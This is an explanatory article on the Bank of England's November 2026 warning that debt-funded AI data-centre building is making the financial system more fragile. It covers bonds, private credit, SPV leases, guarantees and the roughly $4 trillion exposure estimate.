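# The Bank of England's November 2026 warning on debt-funded AI data centres

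## What the Bank of England warned about in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned that the financing of AI infrastructure was making the global financial system more fragile. Companies develop and run AI models in data centres, large buildings that house specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The biggest technology companies used to pay for these mostly out of their own earnings, but they now borrow as well, as do chip manufacturers and data-centre operators.

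The warning comes from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC wrote that AI financing had expanded very rapidly and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is complex because the money often passes through several companies and contracts before it reaches a building site. It is circular when a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products, and opaque because outsiders struggle to see who would bear a loss.

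According to the FPC, the growth of this financing is tying parts of the global financial system more closely together, making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. For example, an insurer might own a data-centre company's bonds, a bank might have lent to a fund that lent to the same company, and a pension fund might own shares in the company's main tenant. If the tenant earns less than expected, all three can lose money at once, although each may have thought it held something different. In the same report, the FPC also warned that more capable AI models were increasing cyber and operational risks.

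### The committee and its powers

The FPC is a committee of the Bank, created by legislation that came into force on 1 April 2013 (Bank of England, 2025). Its main task is to identify, monitor and act to remove or reduce systemic risks, which threaten the financial system and not just one firm. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) lists twelve voting members: Governor Andrew Bailey, four deputy governors, one of the Bank's executive directors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms) and five outside members. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

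The Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012, requires the FPC to publish a Financial Stability Report twice each calendar year. The Bank presents it to Parliament. The November warning therefore appeared in a routine publication rather than an emergency statement. The government is still expected to take notice. Its *Meeting minutes* (2026) show that the Chancellor met the Governor on 26 February to discuss the previous December's report.

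The FPC acts mainly through UK banks and their regulators. It sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold in normal times and that the FPC can release in a crisis. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the FPC kept this buffer at 2% in September. The FPC also makes recommendations to regulators, including one that limits mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income to 15% of new lending across the market.

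The Bank's 2025 stress test examined whether the major UK banks had enough capital to withstand a hypothetical deep recession with rising inflation and interest rates. In the test, their highest-quality capital fell from 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to a low of 11.0%, and no bank had to strengthen its capital position as a result.

The FPC can use these tools to make UK banks better able to bear losses on AI lending, but it cannot directly control how much US technology companies such as Meta and Oracle borrow. The law also forbids it from taking action that would significantly harm the financial sector's ability to contribute to UK growth in the medium or long term.

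### Basic terms

A *hyperscaler* is one of the few companies that build and run the largest cloud data centres, from which other businesses rent computing power. In July 2026 the Bank of England counted five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists six for the November report, the same five plus SpaceX. If that is right, the two reports' totals for "the hyperscalers" cover different companies, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

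A *bond* is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer promises to pay interest and to repay the loan on a fixed date. A bond's price changes as it trades, so an investor who has to sell after the price has fallen can lose money even if the issuer never misses a payment. Rating agencies judge how likely each issuer is to default. They consider *investment-grade* debt unlikely to default, while *high-yield* debt is riskier and pays more interest.

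The *credit spread* is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of similar length. If the government bond yields 4% and the company's bond yields 5%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Spreads widen when investors become nervous, and a company that needs to borrow again then pays more. In July 2026 the FPC reported that corporate credit spreads were in the lower half of their historical range, so investors were asking for relatively little extra return for the risk of default.

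Besides issuing bonds, companies can borrow through *private credit*, which consists of loans made directly to them by *non-bank lenders*. These lenders are funds, insurers and other institutions that lend without taking deposits. The loans are not traded on public markets, so they have no daily price, and bad news about a borrower may take longer to show up in their value.

*Leverage* means borrowing money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. A fund with £10 of its own and £90 borrowed can hold £100 of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses half its capital, and its lenders may ask for more security. It may then have to sell shares, which pushes prices down further for other investors.

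### How the warning grew

The FPC's earlier concern was share prices. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the FPC judged that share valuations appeared stretched on a number of measures and that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. Three weeks later, Bank staff turned to debt in the Bank of England research note *All chips in!* (2025), which Owen Lock and Andrew Walters helped to prepare.

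The staff asked whether a fall in the price of AI-related assets would damage the financial system. Thirty companies heavily affected by AI made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, compared with 26% in late 2022. Even so, the staff thought a fall would not necessarily have severe consequences, because until that year the boom had been mainly in shares. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer without putting the company in default, whereas a borrower's default may cause the lender to default on its own debts.

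Shares can cause the same trouble when investors borrow to hold them. The staff cited the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, which collapsed in March 2021 because it could not meet demands for cash on leveraged positions in technology companies. Large banks had financed those positions, and few outsiders had known how big they were.

In the research note, the staff cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Of this, $1.5 trillion would come from outside the companies' own cash flows, including $800 billion from private credit. The staff concluded that risks to financial stability were likely to grow if debt-financed building went ahead on that scale. They also said that current valuations could turn out to be too low if AI proved as transformative as some experts expect.

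On 2 December 2025 the FPC raised the same point about debt in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), citing industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over the next five years. The hyperscalers would fund much of this from their operations, but the FPC expected about half to come from outside, mostly as debt, which implies more than $2.5 trillion of external money. These figures were industry forecasts, and most of the borrowing had yet to happen. In October, Morgan Stanley had also estimated the external share at about half, though the two sets of estimates may not be independent.

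The December report added that if AI companies' share prices fell sharply, losses on loans to them could make the damage worse. Bailey offered some reassurance at the time, saying in the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* that AI companies, unlike the internet companies of the late 1990s, had "positive cash flows" and were "not created on hope". That argument had weakened by July 2026, when the FPC described the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after they have paid for buildings and equipment, as declining.

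Another part of the warning dates from the spring and at first had little to do with AI. War in the Middle East had driven up energy prices and government bond yields. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the FPC judged that damage to the world economy made it more likely that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause losses at the same time. It has repeated this judgement since, but its reasons have changed. In July it cited the growing use of leverage in share markets as well as the Middle East.

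The July report was the first to set out a framework for monitoring how AI investment and adoption could affect financial stability, and it gave the subject a chapter. The FPC described two channels. One is the financing of infrastructure, where the danger is that companies cannot build what they planned, or cannot raise and repay the money for it. The other is adoption, where businesses and households may take up AI more slowly than investors assume. To follow both, the FPC said it would watch:

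- the capacity of AI companies to build infrastructure;
- the willingness of capital markets to pay for it;
- the capabilities of AI, including its reliability;
- the decisions of businesses and individuals on when and how to adopt it.

In July the FPC said that AI companies had entered 2026 with fairly modest debt, which had helped to contain the immediate risk, but were adding to it so fast that potential risks were "building rapidly". It also called the debt structures they were using opaque, a weakness that the summary of its December report had identified in risky credit markets in general. It found little evidence so far that AI borrowers were crowding other businesses or governments out of the markets.

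Borrowers around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt so far in 2026 by early September, more than double the total for the whole of 2025, according to the record of the FPC's meeting on 25 September, as reported by Dina (2026) in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The figure measures new borrowing over about eight months. The amount outstanding would also include earlier debt that companies have not repaid. Oral (2026), in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper *Dünya*, instead presents the figure as the level that global AI debt had reached.

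At the same meeting, the FPC judged that the chance of linked weaknesses causing losses had risen again. Financial News reported that government bond yields in several advanced economies were at levels not seen since 2008. The financial system had coped, and the FPC described market adjustments as "mostly gradual".

The November report went further than the FPC had in July on how AI financing affects the rest of the financial system. In July the FPC had expected AI to develop broader and deeper connections with the system. In November it said these connections were already deepening, and gave them as one reason why several weaknesses might cause losses at once. It had also said in July that heavy investment in AI infrastructure can push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), and in November it said this may be happening worldwide.

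Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report by Paul Hannon, gives two of the new estimates that accompanied the argument: hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues will exceed $305 billion in 2026, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The first figure is lower than September's $450 billion because it covers only hyperscalers and only bonds, not because borrowing has fallen.

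### The wording on revenue

In a passage of the November report that Morningstar quotes, the FPC wrote that these commitments could come under strain "in a stress" or "if expectations around future AI ...". Slower demand for AI is one way this could happen, but the Bank's wording covers several others.

Revenue can disappoint even while demand grows, because customers may pay less for each use of AI or a company may attract many users but few who pay. In October 2025 the Bank of England's staff listed slow adoption and difficulty earning money from users as separate triggers for a fall in prices. In July 2026 the FPC added that a shortage of chips or electricity could hold back the data centres on which revenue forecasts depend, leaving companies without the capacity to serve their customers.

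A technical advance can have a similar effect. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model, which caused the share prices of many AI industry suppliers to fall. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would continue to need so much computing power, even though demand for AI had not dropped. Suppliers of chips and electricity depend on AI's need for computing power.

The Bank's wording also covers a case where revenue keeps growing quickly but lenders and investors come to expect less than they did when they signed the contracts. A data centre may also earn everything its owners hoped for, but only after the first repayments are due. Bailey included late profits among the risks in remarks that the Bank published on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

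The words "in a stress" also cover financial shocks unrelated to AI's customers. A general rise in borrowing costs or a panic in another market could make it hard for AI companies to refinance their debts, even if their revenue stayed on course.

### What the Bank did not say

In the summary of the November report, the FPC says that stress has become more likely to spread. It does not say how likely, and it did not predict a crash. Faisal points out that the $4 trillion total combines existing debt with promises of future payment, most of which the companies may well keep, so it is not a forecast of losses.

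Bailey came closest to a forecast on 1 October, when he told the BBC there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point". He was talking about prices, not defaults. As Dina reports, he added that investors were pricing every AI company as a winner, and recalled that Netscape had led the early internet before disappearing. On this view, AI could succeed as a technology while many of the people who financed it lose money. Bailey had said much the same in December 2025, when he told reporters he hoped AI would raise productivity across economies, but that this did not mean every company would win.

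The November report also says AI investment has supported global growth, and the FPC found the UK financial system resilient. Recent swings in share prices provided evidence of this resilience. In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value before partly recovering. Some hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often invest with borrowed money) cut their borrowing and made the price moves larger, but the effect on other markets was limited. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) that the Bank thought valuations still looked high on some measures after the falls.

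French government bonds provided a second test. Their yields rose, and hedge funds reducing their leverage seem to have contributed. The Bank of England reported that little of this spread to other markets and that the market for UK government bonds (gilts) functioned well. Both episodes are reasonable evidence that the system can absorb moderate shocks, but weaker evidence about a large one. The FPC said that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also cut their positions in government bonds.

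## Why AI companies now borrow to build, and from whom

A company can pay for a data centre from the cash its business brings in. To spend more than that, it has to use savings, sell new shares or borrow. The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that in 2025, AI-focused companies first needed to invest more than their own cash flows could finance. They turned to outside money, which they raised much faster in the first half of 2026.

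### The financing gap

An invented company shows the arithmetic. It starts with no savings, and the figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 60 | 110 | 160 |
| Free cash flow | 40 | 5 | −30 |
| Dividends and share buybacks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Left over, or short | 20 | −15 | −50 |

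In Year 1 the company saves $20 billion. In Year 2 it is $15 billion short and can pay from those savings. In Year 3 it is $50 billion short with only $5 billion left, so it has to raise $45 billion from shareholders or lenders. It needs outside money because its spending on data centres grew much faster than its cash from operations, which rose by 30%.

The company was already short of cash in Year 2 because it paid its shareholders more than its free cash flow, which was still positive. A company may therefore need outside money before its free cash flow turns negative. Small errors can also change the gap considerably, since it is the difference between two large numbers. If cash from operations in Year 3 were 5% lower, the company would have to raise $51.5 billion, about 14% more than planned.

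A data-centre developer with no other large business earns little until its first tenants pay rent, so it has to raise almost the whole cost of construction from outside lenders and investors.

### Falling free cash flow and rising plans

For its July report, the Bank added up the free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, using company results where available and analysts' forecasts for later quarters. It found that the total was declining and that analysts expected the decline to continue. The measure leaves out interest payments, so as the companies borrow more, their cash after interest will fall faster than the Bank's figures. The total can also hide a deficit at one company, because another's surplus offsets it in the sum but isn't available to cover it.

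The Bank says the decline makes the hyperscalers more dependent on being able to refinance easily in future. A large data-centre programme takes years, so a company that borrows to start one may need to go back to lenders before the first sites bring in revenue, and accept whatever terms they then offer.

Meanwhile, analysts have raised their forecasts of the hyperscalers' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, including chips. When the FPC published its December 2025 report, the average forecast for 2028 compiled by Bloomberg was less than $600 billion. By the July 2026 report, it was over $1 trillion.

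These are forecasts, not commitments. The financing gap need not grow by the same $400 billion, because it would be unchanged if analysts had raised their forecasts of operating cash by as much. But the projected fall in free cash flow suggests that they expect spending to grow faster than operating cash.

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) took a similar view of the timing in its own November 2026 report on financial stability. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported the Fed's finding that the hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow to build data centres, at least until 2026. The Fed also compared the construction with the telecoms and internet boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the telecoms boom.

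Morgan Stanley, a US investment bank, estimates that debt could supply more than half of the outside finance for data centres worldwide between 2026 and 2028, according to figures the Bank of England cited in July. In October 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that about half of all spending would come from outside the companies' own cash flows. Together, the estimates suggest that debt might pay for more than a quarter of the total, though this is only a rough guide because they cover different years.

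### Investment-grade bonds

Most of the borrowing so far has been in investment-grade bonds, especially in US dollars. The usual buyers are pension funds, insurers and mutual funds, which want a steady income for many years. An ordinary hyperscaler bond is a claim on the whole company, so if one data centre earns nothing, the company still owes the money and can pay it from advertising, software or cloud revenue.

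The length of the loans has suited the borrowers. In July the Bank said that debt raised for AI had tended to run for more than ten years. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, the hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for longer than five years, which secured funding for projects that take several years to build.

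The hyperscalers raised more from bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and about as much as the UK government borrowed through gilts over the same months. In November the Bank estimated that the total for 2026 would exceed $305 billion. That is more than double the 2025 figure and, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), about 8% of investment-grade corporate bonds issued worldwide.

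The five hyperscalers owed only 3% of outstanding US dollar investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but they issued over 15% of the new debt in 2026 up to early May. The 3% is a share of debt built up over many years, while the 15% is a share of a few months' borrowing. In a hypothetical market with $100 of debt outstanding, the hyperscalers owe $3. Over a year, companies issue another $20, including $3 from the hyperscalers, and other borrowers repay $12. The hyperscalers then owe $6 out of $108, so their share has almost doubled to 5.6%.

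The Bank cited a Barclays projection that the hyperscalers would finance $240 billion of their 2026 investment with investment-grade debt. By comparison, the six largest US banks together typically issue $150–170 billion a year of senior debt, which a borrower must repay before its other debts. The Bank also cited JP Morgan's forecast that technology would overtake US banks by the end of 2026 as the largest sector in dollar investment-grade debt. If so, investors who buy a broad mix of dollar bonds will own more technology debt, perhaps without having decided to.

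Some of the borrowing is in other currencies. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, includes a separate analysis of large technology companies' growing presence in the euro bond market. Selling bonds in several currencies lets a company reach more lenders, and it also directly exposes investors in more countries to the same few borrowers.

There are good reasons to be relaxed about these bonds. Most of the hyperscalers had low debt relative to their size and credit ratings of AA− or above, among the top four of the ten investment-grade ratings. In the first half of 2026, investors bought the new bonds readily, and credit spreads in the dollar market stayed low.

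This evidence is strong for the highest-rated companies and weaker for the rest. The BIS found that the cost of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, rose for the hyperscalers, and most of all for those with lower ratings. It attributed the increase partly to the volume of new debt and partly to uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off. Investors were still willing to lend, but some were paying more to protect themselves.

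### High-yield bonds and bank loans

Borrowers with weaker credit use the high-yield market, where AI companies quickly became major borrowers. They made up 1% of JP Morgan's high-yield bond index at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for 41% of US high-yield issuance, excluding bonds sold to refinance old debt.

High-yield borrowers often issue new bonds to repay old ones, so AI's share would be below 41% if those bonds were counted. But about $4 of every $10 that investors added to the market went to AI.

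Some of these borrowers are data-centre developers, which sign a lease with a large technology company and then use the promised rent to persuade lenders to pay for construction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed found high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles held the riskier parts of this debt. Business development companies are US funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. Lenders charge a developer more than they would a hyperscaler, because the developer may have few other sources of income if a tenant leaves or the building is late.

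Banks also lend to companies that build data centres and to funds that lend to those companies. The Fed put the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. That is much more than their lending for data centres, because the figure covers their exposure to large technology firms, developers, special purpose vehicles (separate companies that each own and borrow against a project), private credit funds and utilities. A utility, for instance, also borrows to maintain power lines unrelated to AI.

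Bank loans usually have variable interest rates and shorter terms than bonds. A developer can draw the money as construction proceeds, then replace the loan with longer-term debt once tenants are paying rent. This costs less than borrowing the full amount on the first day, but the developer has to find a second lender later.

### Private credit and asset-backed securities

A company that uses private credit can negotiate unusual terms and does not have to publish them. The lenders typically charge more than bond investors would, partly because they cannot easily sell the loan.

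The Bank said "the share of private credit financing AI investment" had risen from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, citing an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This could mean that private credit supplied 34% of the finance for AI, which would measure how much AI companies depend on these lenders. It could also mean that 34% of private credit went to AI, which would measure how much the lenders depend on AI. On either reading, the two had become much more closely linked before the borrowing of 2026 began.

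The hyperscalers often use private credit through a special purpose vehicle. The BIS describes a common arrangement in which several investors provide the vehicle's starting capital, and the vehicle then borrows privately to buy or develop a data centre. This borrowing does not appear in the hyperscaler's own bond issuance, so bond figures alone understate how much debt funds its computing power.

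Companies can also turn future rent into asset-backed securities, which are bonds that investors expect to be repaid from a particular set of assets. Suppose a group of data centres brings in $100 million of rent a year after costs. The owner sells senior bonds, which receive the first $70 million, and junior bonds, which receive the next $30 million. If that income falls to $80 million, the senior bondholders are still paid in full, while the junior bondholders lose two-thirds of their income. Senior bonds therefore suit cautious investors, while junior bonds suit those who accept more risk for a higher return. Morgan Stanley also counts commercial-mortgage-backed securities among the sources of money for data centres. These work in much the same way but are backed by mortgages on the buildings.

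The Bank warned that such structures can place more debt on each data centre. How safe they are depends on the terms, particularly the quality of the leases and guarantees behind them. The Bank found that AI companies' share of the outstanding debt in riskier loans and bonds, asset-backed structures and private credit was still low at the start of 2026, but growing rapidly.

Lenders may soon have to finance more chips. Until July, most of the debt had paid for buildings and their facilities, not the servers and chips inside. JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Chips may lose their value within a few years, but many investors prefer to lend for ten or more. Investors who buy long-dated hyperscaler bonds may therefore not want loans secured on chips, and AI companies may need different lenders as their spending moves from construction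 to equipment.

### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, and it can cut its dividend in a bad year without defaulting. But existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company afterwards, which makes selling shares unattractive to them when the price is low.

Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of what the Bank expects all the hyperscalers to raise from bonds in the whole year. In July the Bank said other hyperscalers were likely to do the same. SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, had recently held the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history, and the Bank expected OpenAI and Anthropic to hold IPOs too.

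The FPC thought share sales could be good for financial stability. Selling shares leaves a company more room to borrow later and gives it another source of money if bond investors lose interest. Still, the FPC expected borrowing to keep growing alongside share sales, because the companies needed more money than earlier forecasts had assumed.

Selling shares is a less dependable substitute for borrowing than these advantages suggest. A company would most want to avoid debt after investors had come to doubt AI, but those doubts would probably have lowered its share price too. Alphabet sold its shares in a quarter when AI companies' share prices were rising fast.

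### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from less than $250 billion to almost $700 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Amount | Borrowers | Debt | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 billion | Five hyperscalers | Investment-grade | Forecast for 2026 | Barclays, cited by the Bank of England in July |
| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers, six on Faisal's list | Bonds | Forecast for 2026 | Bank of England in November, reported by Morningstar |
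| About $450 billion | AI-related borrowers worldwide | AI-related debt | January to early September 2026 | FPC meeting in September |
| Over $680 billion | Borrowers for "advanced computing" | Public and some private securities | 2026, up to October | Fed, reported by Lichtenberg |

The two forecasts for hyperscalers are compatible. Barclays made its projection by July, and the Bank published its own in November, apparently with SpaceX included. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the original five companies but does not say who made the estimate. Barclays' figure falls within that range, and the Bank's is just above it, perhaps because of SpaceX.

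The $450 billion figure from September covers the whole AI industry but only about eight months, while the Fed's figure covers nearly two months more. If borrowing had continued at its average pace up to early September, about $55 billion a month, the total would have reached roughly $550 billion by late October. The Fed's figure is about $130 billion higher than that, which must reflect faster borrowing, a wider definition or both.

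Even the Fed's figure is incomplete. According to EconoTimes, the Fed counted public deals and securities sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale. It left out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, in which a borrower deals directly with a limited group of investors. Much private credit works this way, so the true total is probably higher. The Fed said that private deals made the total hard to measure.

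The Fed also estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing was outstanding. If this covers roughly the same kinds of debt as the $680 billion, about three-fifths of it is less than a year old, so most of it has not yet been through a downturn and little has come due. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, gave a different total of over $800 billion by the end of the year. His figure covers all the debt on the balance sheets of seven large companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle), including what they borrowed for other purposes.

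Percentages differ for similar reasons. The May figure of 15% for the hyperscalers' share of investment-grade issuance covers a few months in the US dollar market, while the November figure of 8% covers a full year in all markets worldwide, so the two do not show a fall. The Fed found that advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade issuance in 2026, compared with less than 6% in 2023. It counted more borrowers than the five hyperscalers and compared them only with non-financial companies, which leaves out the banks' large bond sales.

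### What has changed since the first half of 2026

Borrowing has become more expensive for everyone. In November the ECB reported that major central banks were raising interest rates, that investors expected further increases and that long-term government bond yields had risen considerably. Higher government yields raise companies' borrowing costs even if lenders consider the companies no riskier than before.

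In the Fed's November report, as 樊 describes it, investment-grade credit spreads were almost unchanged and high-yield spreads were slightly wider. Investors had not turned against highly rated companies, and the favourable evidence from the first half of the year still broadly held for them. Their existing long-term bonds also protect them, because the interest on fixed-rate bonds doesn't rise with market rates.

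A rise in interest rates hurts weaker borrowers more. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion on a data centre that earns $700 million a year after running costs. At 6% interest, it pays $600 million and keeps $100 million. If it has to refinance at 7%, interest takes all $700 million, even if the tenant pays every bill. For a hyperscaler with $130 billion of operating cash, the extra $100 million would be less than 0.1% of that cash. The Bank of England said in November that weaker borrowers faced higher refinancing costs, according to EconoTimes.

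Private credit has become a less certain source of funding. In July the FPC noted that investors in several funds were asking for their money back and that some funds were limiting withdrawals. By November the Fed was reporting lower prices for business development companies, continued limits on withdrawals and more money leaving than coming in. A fund in that position has less to lend, even if its managers like the project.

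Concern about AI has also grown. In September and October the Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in its May survey. The sample is small, and the answers also covered AI-driven cyberattacks and high share prices. But respondents did mention complex AI financing, and the Fed found that worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans were holding share prices back. Companies that hope to sell shares instead of borrowing now have to persuade more sceptical investors.

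None of this has slowed the borrowing so far. The ECB said that AI companies were still adding debt and called the industry's move into debt finance a "rapid shift" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, chip manufacturers and data-centre operators together were issuing more bonds than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. It expects the companies' financing needs to rise again in 2027, with the money coming from investment-grade bonds, riskier loans and bonds, private credit, and public and private shares, Morningstar reports.

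## Leases, guarantees and the $4 trillion estimate

A technology company can use a data centre for decades by promising to pay rent to another company, which borrows the money to build it. Bond totals leave out most of these promises. In November 2026 the Bank of England added them to the hyperscalers' debts and got a total of more than $4 trillion.

### How an SPV borrows for a technology company

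An invented data centre that costs $10 billion shows how the arrangement works.

1. The technology company and an investment fund set up an SPV, which will own the data centre and do nothing else.
2. The fund supplies most of the $2 billion of equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The technology company supplies the rest, often as land or unfinished buildings.
3. The SPV borrows the other $8 billion from insurers, pension funds and private credit funds. Their claim is on the building and its rent.
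4. The technology company leases the whole building for $900 million a year, starting when construction ends.
5. The technology company, or another company with strong credit, promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if the lease ends early or the tenant stops paying.

The parties usually sign these contracts at about the same time, because few lenders would put up $8 billion before a tenant had committed. At 6.5%, the SPV owes its lenders $520 million in interest in the first full year, which leaves $380 million of the rent to repay debt, cover running costs and pay the owners.

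The $8 billion does not appear as debt in the technology company's accounts unless the company controls the SPV. Under US accounting rules, a company must include an SPV's debts in its own accounts if it both directs the activities that most affect the SPV's results and has a share of the SPV's losses or gains that could be significant.

The lease enters the accounts only once the building is ready to use. The company then records a liability equal to the present value of the rent it has committed to pay, including rent for a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew. In the example, at a 5% discount rate, a 20-year lease would create a liability of about $11.2 billion and a four-year lease one of about $3.2 billion.

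A short lease keeps a company's recorded liability small and lets the company leave if its plans change. But the lenders' loan may run for many years after the company leaves, and a guarantee offsets some of that risk.

The interest rates on recent deals show how much lenders value a strong company's promise to pay. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, borrowed $8.5 billion at about 7% against a contract with Meta. If the loan isn't repaid, the lenders have only limited claims on CoreWeave itself. Fermi, an energy and data-centre developer without such a customer behind its loans, paid 12.3% to 16.9% to borrow against turbines and other equipment.

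CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, due in 2031, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, Faisal reports. Meta's involvement explains only part of the difference from the 7% on the $8.5 billion loan, because the loan is secured and closed before the latest trading in the bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) of the 19 November meeting noted that credit spreads had widened sharply for some lower-quality AI borrowers. Still, a gap of 11 percentage points suggests that many lenders to smaller AI companies are relying on the large customer.

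A company other than the tenant can guarantee a lease. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, then shrinks over 20 years.

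### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used an SPV to finance Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a US investment firm. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%, and they agreed to share the development costs in the same proportions. They expected the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

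Most of Blue Owl's money was borrowed. An SPV on its side of the venture sold about $27 billion of bonds, due in 2049, in a private offering. The investment manager Pimco was the largest buyer. Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs is about $21.6 billion. The SPV probably borrowed more than that partly because it owes interest during construction, before Meta pays any rent.

The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own AA−. A new company with one unfinished property could hardly have earned that rating without Meta's promises.

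Meta agreed to lease the whole campus once construction finishes, for a first term of four years with options to extend. Because Meta can leave long before the bonds fall due, it also gave the venture a *residual value guarantee* covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends the lease or does not renew it, and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference in cash, up to a cap and subject to certain conditions.

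The table shows how such a guarantee works, with invented figures in billions of dollars. The tenant leaves while the SPV still owes $20 billion. The guaranteed value is $22 billion, and the tenant's payment is capped at $15 billion.

| Value of the campus | Tenant pays | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 0 |

When the value falls to $12 billion, the tenant bears the whole loss. When it falls to $4 billion, the cap limits the tenant's payment, so the owners lose everything they had left and the lenders lose $1 billion.

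If Meta left Hyperion in the early years and the campus had lost value, Meta would probably bear most of the loss. Cape Fear Advisors put the maximum payment under Meta's guarantees at $28 billion, about as much as the SPV borrowed, and apparently all or most of that is for this campus. Meta could also lose the value of its 20% stake. Blue Owl's funds would lose next, and then the bondholders.

Bondholders could still lose money if the conditions for a payment were not met or if Meta could not pay. The guarantee will also expire before 2049 unless the campus opens in 2033 or later. After it expires, bondholders will depend on the rent and the value of the campus, although the SPV may have repaid much of the debt by then.

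Meta has the most reason to leave if it needs less computing power than it expected. Other potential tenants may then need less too, so the campus could be worth least when the guarantee is needed.

Meta has not recorded a liability for the Louisiana guarantee. Cape Fear Advisors quote its explanation that payments "are not probable". This follows the US rule that a company records such a payment when it becomes probable.

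If Meta counts only the first four years of rent, it is relying on two judgements: that it is not reasonably certain to renew the lease, and that it will probably not have to pay under the guarantee. Both can be true, because Meta might expect to renew without being certain of it, or expect the campus to hold its value if it leaves. But together they keep most of the cost of a long stay, and all of the cost of an early exit, off its balance sheet.

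### What the $4 trillion includes

According to EconoTimes, the Bank's November estimate adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to the debt that hyperscalers have already issued, for a total of slightly more than $4 trillion. A backup facility is a promise to provide money if another source fails.

Going by Faisal's list, the total covers SpaceX and the five hyperscalers the Bank identified in July, although Morningstar does not name the companies. SpaceX's inclusion is plausible because it has become a large buyer of computing power. Cape Fear Advisors describe a SpaceX lease on AI chips worth up to $51.3 billion, which relies on SpaceX's own credit.

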